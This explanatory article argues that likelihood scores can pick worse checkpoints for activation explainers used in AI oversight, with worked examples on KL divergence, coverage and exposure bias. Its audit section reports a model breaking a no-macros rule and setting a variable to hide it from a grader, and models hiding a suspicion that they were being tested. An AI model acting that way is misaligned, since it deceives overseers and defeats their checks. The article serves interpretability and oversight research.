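# Why likelihood scores can mislead checkpoint selection for interpretability tools

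## Explainer models, likelihood scores and the choice of a checkpoint

An explainer model is a language model that researchers train to put another language model's internal state into words. Language models compute with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. An explainer takes some of those numbers, often with a question about them, and writes a sentence or short passage about what they represent. AI developers use explainers to look for things a model leaves out of its answers, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it.

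Training an explainer produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one. Developers usually compare them by likelihood score, which measures how well each checkpoint predicts a set of reference explanations, one word at a time. People who use the finished tool have no reference explanation and read whatever the tool writes. A checkpoint can score higher than another and still write worse explanations, so the choice of metric affects what overseers believe about the model being explained.

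### Activations and the models that explain them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces about 13 million numbers. These numbers encode what the model has inferred about the text, including what language it is in and who seems to be writing.

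Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are older tools for interpreting activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks activations for one property. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a large fixed set of features, which are directions in activation space that tend to match recognisable concepts. Both take little compute to run, but a probe covers only the property it was trained to detect, and someone still has to work out what each autoencoder feature means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) took a more direct approach in *LatentQA*. They copied the model under study (the target model), patched activations into the copy, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them in ordinary English. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a model an activation verbaliser in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

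Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a broader mix of tasks, hoping for explainers that could handle questions far from anything in their training data. They called the result an activation oracle. Building one goes like this:

1. Run the target model on a piece of text and save one or more activations from a chosen layer. For training, Karvonen and colleagues took them from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the stack.
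2. Write a prompt for the oracle, which normally starts out as a copy of the target model. The prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder token for each activation (in practice a plain question mark), then a question, for instance whether the text is positive in tone.
3. Run the oracle on that prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the vector that the oracle holds at the matching placeholder.
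4. Compare the oracle's predictions with the reference answer, token by token, and adjust its weights so that the reference answer becomes more probable.

The addition in step 3 follows a simple rule. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and $\mathbf{v}$ is the saved activation, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\| \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

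The fraction keeps only the direction of $\mathbf{v}$. Multiplying by $\|\mathbf{h}\|$ gives it the length of the vector already there, so activations from different layers have a comparable scale. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder's vector instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the vectors at the placeholders grew during training, by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and by a factor of 100,000 with injection after the second.

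Step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes cross-entropy loss, the same likelihood score that developers later use to choose a version. The training set had about a million examples. In some 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activation in web pages and chat logs. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions, mostly about a single activation, because an oracle given a whole sequence of activations can reconstruct the input text and answer from that. The remaining 64,000 were questions about the instructions the target model had received. Three fifths of the references are therefore ordinary text rather than explanations, so a loss averaged over the whole mixture largely measures how well the oracle predicts web text and chat.

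The tests were quite different. One used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle for the word, and it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also report that the oracle often guesses wrong. Its training doesn't teach it to express doubt, so it tends to answer even when it has no grounds to.

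### Natural language autoencoders and feature explainers

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. The design, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pairs two models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and has to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$, the text must have carried a good deal of the information. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

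$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the pair does no better than always predicting the average.

A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use at the cut to predict what comes next. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce that list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The verbalizer's warm start is next-token training, so it raises the likelihood of the reference text, which is another model's guess about what the activation contains.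 The warm start typically brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for text the reconstructor can use, raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the explanations get better on some measures and worse on others.

Feature explainers have a narrower use, which is to describe individual sparse-autoencoder features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted each feature's vector at the explainer's embedding layer, where word vectors normally enter. They again trained with cross-entropy, using short reference labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. To evaluate the explainers, however, they had the models write descriptions. A second language model compared each description with the label, and a simulator tested whether the description predicted where in a text the feature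 would be active.

### What overseers use explanations for

Anthropic used NLAs in its checks on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in the NLA explanations, even before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The auditors suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this case to argue for a tool that works without a question, because it is hard to imagine what question would have led the auditors to this discovery.

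In another case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro even though the task instructions forbade macros, and set a variable declaring that it had not. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion in writing.

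The second use is monitoring models continuously during training or deployment. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team considers this urgent. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the output may catch less. Tools that turn activations into text already feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

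NLA explanations contain false specifics at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic raised a different worry in a post on activation oracles. A target model might have picked up several clues about a user without combining them, and an oracle could combine them and answer that the user is Irish. The answer would then reflect the oracle's inference rather than the target's. An overseer can't easily tell from the text which model made the inference, so the choice of explainer version matters a great deal.

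### The likelihood score and how it differs from use

Suppose a reference text has $N$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_N$, and let $x$ stand for everything the explainer receives: the injected activation and, if there is one, the question. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

with natural logarithms. A token that the explainer predicts with certainty costs nothing. One that it gives a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.1 costs 2.30. For a whole dataset, the token-mean version adds up the cost of every token in every reference and divides by the number of tokens, so a long reference counts for more than a short one. Cross-entropy loss is another name for the same number. Perplexity is the NLL exponentiated: an NLL of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the value for a fair choice between two tokens at every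 step. It ranks versions in the same order as the NLL.

The condition in the formula, $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$, is the preceding tokens of the reference text. In this procedure, called teacher forcing, the explainer predicts the fourth token from the correct first three, even if it would have written something different. This makes scoring fast, since the model can process the whole reference in a single pass.

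In free generation, the explainer has no reference text to follow. Each token it picks is added to the prompt and affects the next prediction, so if the third word is wrong, the explainer has to predict the fourth from a prompt that contains the error. The NLL also depends on the probability of the reference token, regardless of whether that token was the explainer's first choice or its fifth, while a reader sees only the token the explainer picked.

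### Why developers choose by loss

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Checkpoint selection means choosing which copy to use, by default the one with the lowest loss on examples held back from training.

Choosing a checkpoint by its loss, the default, has several practical advantages. The code already exists, because training computes the same quantity, and evaluating a checkpoint takes one pass per example with no text to generate. Loss also changes smoothly. If the probability of the right word rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the loss falls, while a test that marks written answers as right or wrong may show no change. Using loss also avoids grading free text, which is slow to set up and noisy. When Li and colleagues compared their language-model judge with a person on 100 pairs of descriptions, the two preferences matched in 64. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues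 found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores of their own activation oracles by about 10% in either direction. A developer comparing two neighbouring checkpoints could easily mistake noise of that size for progress.

Loss has been a good guide in some decisions about explainers. Karvonen and colleagues compared injection after the oracle's first layer with injection after its second. On Llama-3.3-70B, injection after the second layer gave about 10% lower training loss, and the oracles that used the first layer did 1 to 11% worse on the three tasks the team tested. This was a choice between designs, though, rather than between checkpoints of one run.

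For the team's Claude Haiku 3.5 oracles, changing the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) sometimes moved performance on yes/no questions and on open-ended questions in opposite directions. No single number could have ranked the settings correctly for both. The team chose a learning rate using measures close to the training data, such as validation loss, and separate held-out tests. The rate they chose was not the best one for yes/no questions.

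Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used loss to decide how much to scale an activation before passing it to the verbalizer. At each scale, they compared warm-start training on the correct summaries with training on randomised ones, and kept the scale with the widest gap in final loss. A wide gap suggests that the verbalizer is getting information from the activation. They say the method takes little compute but is imperfect, partly because a larger scale can shift the loss before any training.

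### A four-token example

A small invented case, modelled on the Russian-speaker episode, shows how the lower loss can belong to the worse explainer. The reference text is "The user is Russian", treated as four tokens. Two checkpoints give the reference tokens these probabilities under teacher forcing:

| Reference token | Checkpoint A: probability | Cost | Checkpoint B: probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
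| The | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| user | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Russian | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Mean (NLL)** | | **0.34** | | **0.44** |

At the fourth position, checkpoint A also gives a probability of 0.60 to a wrong nationality, say Polish. Checkpoint B gives the reference token the highest probability at every position. Choosing the checkpoint with the lower loss keeps A. But when both write freely, taking the most likely token at each step, A writes "The user is Polish" and B writes "The user is Russian", which matches the reference.

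A scores better by 0.92 in total on the first three tokens and worse by only 0.51 on the fourth. The two scores would be equal only if A's probability for "Russian" fell to 0.20. But an overseer learns nothing from the first three words. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the nationality led the auditors to the faulty training data, and an explainer that wrote "Polish" would have sent them looking in the wrong place.

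The result depends on how the checkpoints choose tokens. If they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, A would produce the exact reference sentence about 26% of the time and B about 17%, because B more often opens with some other word. We can't tell from the four numbers whether those other openings lead to good paraphrases or to errors. Once either checkpoint has written "The user is", though, B continues with the right nationality 50% of the time and A 30%.

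## What a likelihood score measures and what it cannot see

Checkpoint A scored higher in the four-token comparison because it assigned higher probability to three words that gave an overseer no information. Over many references, a likelihood score measures how closely the probabilities an explainer assigns to whole texts match how often the source of the references would write them. An explainer can score well and still write nonsense most of the time, and one that writes only good explanations can score badly.

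### The entropy floor

Most activations allow more than one good explanation. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the references (an annotator or another language model) writes text $y$ for input $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability the explainer gives that text. The expected cost of a whole reference is the average of $-\ln q$ over texts drawn from $p$. Adding and subtracting $\ln p$ splits it in two:

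$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\ln q] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\ln p]}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\ln \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the references, which is the expected NLL of a perfect explainer. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected NLL from using $q$ instead of $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no explainer can have an average NLL below the entropy. For texts of equal length, dividing each term by the number of tokens gives the NLL per token.

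Suppose half the references for some activation read "The user is Russian" and half read "The user's first language is Russian". A perfect explainer gives each wording a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, per text (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The loss arises because the references vary, even though the explainer has made no mistake.

The entropy doesn't depend on the explainer, so developers commonly ignore it in training, as Kang and Hashimoto (2020) note in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. When two checkpoints are scored on the same references, the difference in their expected loss equals the difference in their KL divergence. The loss is therefore a sound way to rank checkpoints by their fit to the reference distribution. Whether it also ranks their explanations well depends on how the KL divergence weights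 different errors.

### Why a missing reference costs more than a bad explanation

The divergence is $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, so each text counts in proportion to how often the references contain it. A text that never appears among the references has a weight of zero, however often the explainer writes it. Nonsense raises the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from good text. Halving the probability of every good text adds just 0.69 nats, but the divergence grows without limit as the probability the explainer gives to any single reference approaches zero.

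Two new explainers, C and D, are scored on the same two Russian references. C gives 0.999 to the first wording and 0.001 to the second, so everything it writes is correct. D gives 0.25 to each wording and the remaining 0.5 to gibberish. C's expected loss is 3.45 nats per text and D's is 1.39, so a developer choosing by loss would pick D, even though half of its explanations would be gibberish. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights texts by how often the explainer writes them and would rule D out, but computing it requires the probability that the reference source would have written each generated text.

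*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed the same preference by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data from several clusters. The fit with the lowest KL divergence stretched over all the data and put a lot of probability where there was no data. Two other measures of distance each gave a fit that covered one cluster well and missed the rest.

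Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines from news text, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model receives. One headline said a Microsoft upgrade would arrive on Thursday, although the source passage gave no day. A model that gives such headlines high probability has to invent days for other stories too. The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3 nats, compared with 20.5 for the others, so about a third of the data produced nearly half the total loss.

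Explainers probably have a similar problem. When a warm-start summary for a natural language autoencoder names a detail that the activation doesn't hold, likelihood training rewards the verbalizer for guessing such details. Kang and Hashimoto dropped the highest-loss examples after an initial period of ordinary training, and raters judged the resulting model's headlines to be as accurate as the human-written ones.

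### A model that writes nonsense 99% of the time

How bad can the writing get before the loss gives it away? Theis and colleagues answer with a mixture. Let $g$ be a good model and $b$ a terrible one. To produce a text, the mixture uses $g$ with probability 0.01 and $b$ with probability 0.99. For any reference $y$,

$$-\ln\big[0.01\,g(y) + 0.99\,b(y)\big] \;\le\; -\ln\big[0.01\,g(y)\big] \;=\; -\ln g(y) + \ln 100$$

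The mixture therefore loses at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, per text compared with the good model, regardless of length. For a 100-token text, that is at most 0.046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by under 5%. Theis and colleagues were writing about images, where models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats even at 32 by 32 pixels.

The score stays so good because of teacher forcing. At each token, the mixture's prediction is an average of the two models' predictions, weighted by how well each has predicted the text so far. Suppose $b$ picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 and $g$ gives the first reference token a probability of 0.1. That token raises the weight on $g$ from 1% to 99%, because it was 10,000 times more likely under $g$ than under $b$. The mixture therefore incurs almost all of the 4.6-nat penalty on the first token and predicts the rest about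 as well as $g$ would. In free generation, the first token comes from $b$ 99 times out of 100, and the text that follows it is then nonsense too.

A penalty this small can easily reverse a choice between checkpoints. If one checkpoint writes well and has an NLL of 1.50, and the good part of a mixture scores 1.44, the mixture as a whole scores at most 1.49 and would be selected. The penalty per token depends heavily on length, though. On one-token answers it could be up to 4.6 nats, which would be obvious, so the argument applies most strongly to explainers that write paragraphs.

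It also applies only to generating explanations. A developer who used the mixture only to compare two finished explanations would get nearly the same ranking as from $g$ alone, because mixing lowers both log probabilities by about the same amount. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification, where a mixture that generates terrible samples can still classify very well.

An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such an extreme mixture. Theis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models with better likelihood produced samples that fooled human observers more often. That study used small image patches, and all its models had been trained for likelihood. The checkpoints of a single supervised run are also all trained for likelihood, so loss may predict quality better among them than the worst case suggests. We have less reason to expect this once reinforcement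 learning has changed the objective, as it does for natural language autoencoders.

It is simpler to build the converse case, a model with good outputs and a poor likelihood. A lookup table of training images produces perfect-looking pictures but has a terrible likelihood on new images. Similarly, an explainer that always chose the right entry from a set of vetted explanations would serve an overseer well, but it would give zero probability to any reference explanation with different wording. One such reference makes the average loss infinite.

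### More right answers, higher loss

Confidence can also make loss diverge from answer quality, even when every answer is a single word. The table compares four invented checkpoints on the same ten yes/no questions. Each checkpoint gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability.

| Checkpoint | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 on six questions, 0.4 on four | 60% | 0.67 |
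| F | 0.99 on eight, 0.01 on two | 80% | 0.93 |
| G | 0.6 on nine, 0.4 on one | 90% | 0.55 |
| H | 0.8 on eight, 0.2 on two | 80% | 0.50 |

An explainer that training moves from E to F gets two more questions right, but its loss rises by more than a third. F's two mistakes, at 4.61 nats each, account for 99% of its total loss. From G to H, the loss falls even though the explainer gets one more question wrong.

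Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out the general relation. For a model with accuracy $a$ that always gives its chosen answer the same confidence $c$,

$$\text{NLL} = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Setting this equal to an older checkpoint's loss gives the accuracy that a more confident checkpoint must exceed to score better. To score better than E, a checkpoint with 99% confidence needs about 86% accuracy, so F's 80% is too low. As confidence approaches 100%, so does the required accuracy.

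F's loss reflects a real defect, since its probabilities are badly wrong on two questions. That matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to judge how far to trust an answer. An overseer who reads only the answers benefits from F's extra accuracy and never sees the 0.99. Rescaling F's confidence from 0.99 to 0.8 turns it into H and cuts the loss to 0.50 without changing any answers, so calibrating checkpoints before comparing them would prevent this particular selection error. Researchers have measured the effect in real training runs. Veličković and colleagues found that the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses on inputs longer than those in the training data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that a model kept getting better at separating right from wrong options while its validation loss rose.

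Averaging over a long text also hides a single wrong word. If a 200-token explanation contains one decisive detail and the explainer gives the correct detail a probability of 0.01, the error adds 0.023 nats to the average. Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a broad class of transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model copies some string confidently at every length, then for long enough inputs there is another string, different in one digit, that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in average loss. This happens because one changed digit in a very long input barely changes the model's predictions, so the model still writes out the original string. The researchers observed the trend in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using strings of 0s that ended in a 1. As the strings grew, the model's probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while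 its average loss approached its loss on strings of only 0s.

### When low loss does guarantee good text

A small enough KL divergence rules all of this out. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The event could be that an explanation names the wrong nationality. If that is true of 2% of the references and the TV is 0.10, the explainer names the wrong nationality at most 12% of the time. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance:

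$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The divergence here is for whole texts. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, point out what follows for language models: a gap of $\varepsilon$ nats per token becomes $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ tokens, so a model that is very accurate at each step may come with hardly any guarantee about what it writes. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares with Pinsker's, still gives a bound there, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. For explanations of 100 tokens, the better of the two gives:

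| Gap above the floor, per token (nats) | Gap per text (nats) | Largest possible TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 0.046 | 4.6 | 0.995 |

The last row is the gap of the mixture that writes nonsense 99% of the time, when its good part matches the references perfectly. Its true distance is 0.99, so the bound is close to the truth in that case. The guarantee assumes that the explainer samples from its own probabilities, and even then the text is only guaranteed to be about as good as the references. Because the bound is a worst case, a model 0.02 nats per token above the floor may write very well, but the loss alone can't establish that. The model could also write badly, for example because errors build up as it continues its own text.

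A developer needs to know the floor to use the table, but a held-out loss gives only the sum of the floor and the gap. An NLL of 1.20 per token could be an entropy of 1.199 with a gap of 0.001, or an entropy of 0.70 with a gap of 0.50. Separating the two requires the probability that the reference source would have given each text, and nobody has that for human annotators or web pages. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names one exception, when the references come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

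Some explainers fit that description because a language model wrote their reference summaries. A developer who recorded that model's probabilities could compute its entropy and subtract it from the explainer's loss. The result would overstate the gap, since the model read the full text, while the explainer receives only an activation and may be unable to predict everything in the summary. The result is still useful as an upper bound, because a small value would mean that the true gap is also small.

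The loss is easier to interpret on short factual answers, because its floor can't be below zero. If an oracle has an average NLL of 0.05 on yes/no questions, it can be wrong on at most 7% of them, because each wrong answer means it gave the right one a probability of 0.5 or less, for a loss of at least 0.69 nats. The developer can use this bound only if they compute the loss on those questions separately, because the web text and chat logs in the activation oracles' training mixture have a much higher floor.

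### Coverage and later success

Developers often choose a checkpoint as a starting point for something else. They may train it further with reinforcement learning, as with the verbalizer after its warm start, or draw several outputs and keep the best. In either case the model must produce a good text at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile for this:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

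The coverage profile is the share of reference texts whose probability under the reference distribution is at least $N$ times their probability under the model, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's tail. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

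KL divergence puts an upper bound of $\mathrm{KL}/\ln(N/e)$ on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, but this bound is often useless for long texts. With a gap of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats, and bringing the bound down to 10% would take around $e^{101}$ samples. Real models can have far better coverage than the bound guarantees. When Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage didn't get worse. They also prove that training by likelihood tends to produce good coverage even where the cross-entropy is very large. Their objection is to using cross-entropy to predict success or to choose between models.

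In another of their experiments, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then deteriorated. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the fine-tuning graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell which rule applied. A simplified version with two candidate paths shows how this can happen. A checkpoint that gives each path a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that gives the common path 0.9 has a loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. With a single attempt, the second checkpoint is right 82% of the time and the first 50%. With eight attempts, the first finds the correct path 99.6% of the time and the second only 95.7%, because it rarely tries the uncommon path. In the experiment itself, KL and coverage predicted success about equally well when $N$ was small, and coverage did better when it was large.

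So an overseer who reads one explanation per activation could still be better off with the checkpoint that has the lower loss. The case against that checkpoint is strongest when it will be sampled many times or trained further. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in mathematics. Over four passes through the training data, a Llama-3-8B model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while its chance of a correct answer in 256 attempts fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had become overconfident in its most likely answers, many of which were wrong.

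Two papers from August 2026 support the link to later training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, models that initially had almost no chance of producing the desired text failed to learn it from sparse rewards. *TailSFT* compares how much coverage ordinary fine-tuning gains and loses on problems the base model could sometimes solve. A filtered form of fine-tuning preserved or improved coverage in all 11 combinations of dataset and benchmark where the estimated loss was larger than the gain.

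*The Coverage Principle* proposes choosing checkpoints by tournament. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other, counts the held-out references to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and keeps the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. This needs only the whole-text probabilities that an ordinary loss evaluation already computes. In the graph experiment, it picked better checkpoints for best-of-$N$ than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. It would also reject the mixture of Theis and colleagues if the good model were among the candidates and $N$ were 50, because the mixture makes practically every reference about 100 times less likely than the good model does.

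The tournament still tests a checkpoint on the exact wording of the references, so an explainer that gives the right nationality in different words counts as missing the reference. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe a looser version that uses only the final answer, but for free-form explanations someone would have to generate texts and decide which give the same answer.

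## Errors that build up when a model reads its own output

Every likelihood score, including the whole-text probabilities that a coverage tournament compares, comes from teacher forcing, where the checkpoint predicts each token from the reference text before it. The score therefore can't measure what a checkpoint does after its own mistake. In free generation, a checkpoint that writes "Polish" instead of "Russian" has to predict the rest of the text with that error in its context.

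Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that a model's mistakes can accumulate quickly along a sequence when it reads its own output. Ranzato and colleagues soon gave the problem its usual name, exposure bias. The model is given only correct prefixes during training, so it isn't trained to continue from a wrong one, and one bad word may make another more likely. Researchers have since disagreed about how much harm this does.

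### How fast errors can grow

The standard bound comes from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded decisions. In text generation, each decision is the choice of the next token given the prefix. Suppose the reference source has one right token at each step, the explanation has $T$ tokens, and the explainer picks a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ whenever the prefix is correct.

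1. Until the first error, the explainer's own text is identical to the reference, so its error rate is still $\varepsilon$.
2. The first error therefore falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. In the worst case the explainer never recovers, and all $T-t+1$ tokens from there on are wrong.

Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong tokens}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

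The looser bound of $\varepsilon T^2$ also covers error rates that vary by position, with $\varepsilon$ as their average. If the explainer recovers fully from its errors, so that its error rate returns to $\varepsilon$ whatever it has already written, the expected number of errors is only $\varepsilon T$.

| Length (tokens) | Error rate per token | Wrong tokens, full recovery | Wrong tokens, no recovery | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
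|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114 | 400 |

The "no recovery" column uses the exact chance that an error has occurred by step $t$, which is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. In the last row, the bound exceeds the length of the text, so it is not useful. Without recovery, a text ten times as long contains between 57 and 90 times as many wrong tokens.

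Under teacher forcing, two checkpoints that each get 1% of tokens wrong after correct prefixes look equally accurate, even if one writes 2 wrong tokens in a 200-token explanation and the other writes 114. The practical question is therefore how well real models recover from their own errors.

### Measurements that disagree

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how error grows in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. As a stand-in for the true source of text, they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They defined the error at each step as the expected log ratio of the stand-in's probability for the next token to the model's.

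Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the average error per token over the first $l$ tokens when the prefixes are real text, and $R_l$ the total error over $l$ tokens when the prefixes are the model's own. Their two measures are

$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_l}{\varepsilon_l}, \qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100\cdot\frac{R_l - l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}$$

If errors did not build up, the first would equal $l$ and the second would be zero. The first grew almost quadratically with length. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 39% with plain sampling. The curve has the shape the theory predicts, but the errors were far below the worst case of $\varepsilon T^2$, which over several hundred tokens would allow several hundred times the baseline error. Greedy decoding reached about 1.6 times the baseline.

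Perplexity doesn't measure this excess because its logarithm is the per-step error on real prefixes plus a constant. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9997 between log perplexity and $\varepsilon_l$, but only 0.40 between log perplexity and $R_l/l$. The points in that comparison are text lengths rather than models, so we can't use the 0.40 to estimate how often perplexity would pick the wrong checkpoint. Their comparison of decoding methods is better evidence, because the same model, with the same perplexity, had anywhere from 25% to 70% excess error depending on how it chose its tokens.

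He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the claim more directly by checking whether a model writes better after real text than after its own. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and gave it a 20-token opening, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model itself. Then they scored the next 20 tokens. Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the gain did not grow with the length of the prefix. Human raters scored continuations of real prefixes about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the preceding text, and these gains did not clearly grow with prefix length either.

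Tianxing He and colleagues also shuffled the words of real prefixes. This lowered the model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with real text, by 6 to 10%, but the loss shrank as the model wrote further past the shuffled part. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it stops errors from accumulating.

Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. He et al. trained their model on the same kind of text that supplied the prefixes, while Arora et al. tested GPT-2 without the Wikipedia fine-tuning. The measures differ too. A single very unlikely token can add a lot to a log ratio but hardly anything to an average quality rating.

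For explainers, the bigger limitation of the prefix-swap test is that it rewards text that reads well. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of a British-decorated air vice-marshal by saying he flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war. He et al. saw no noticeable difference in quality between such samples and ones that followed real prefixes. Readability is a reasonable standard for open-ended writing, which has no single correct continuation. But when an explanation of an activation makes a false claim, a smooth continuation usually adds another.

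Recovery looks much worse on a task where every step has a right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. They edited the chat history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked only the latest addition, so a model could start from a wrong total and still get the turn right. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

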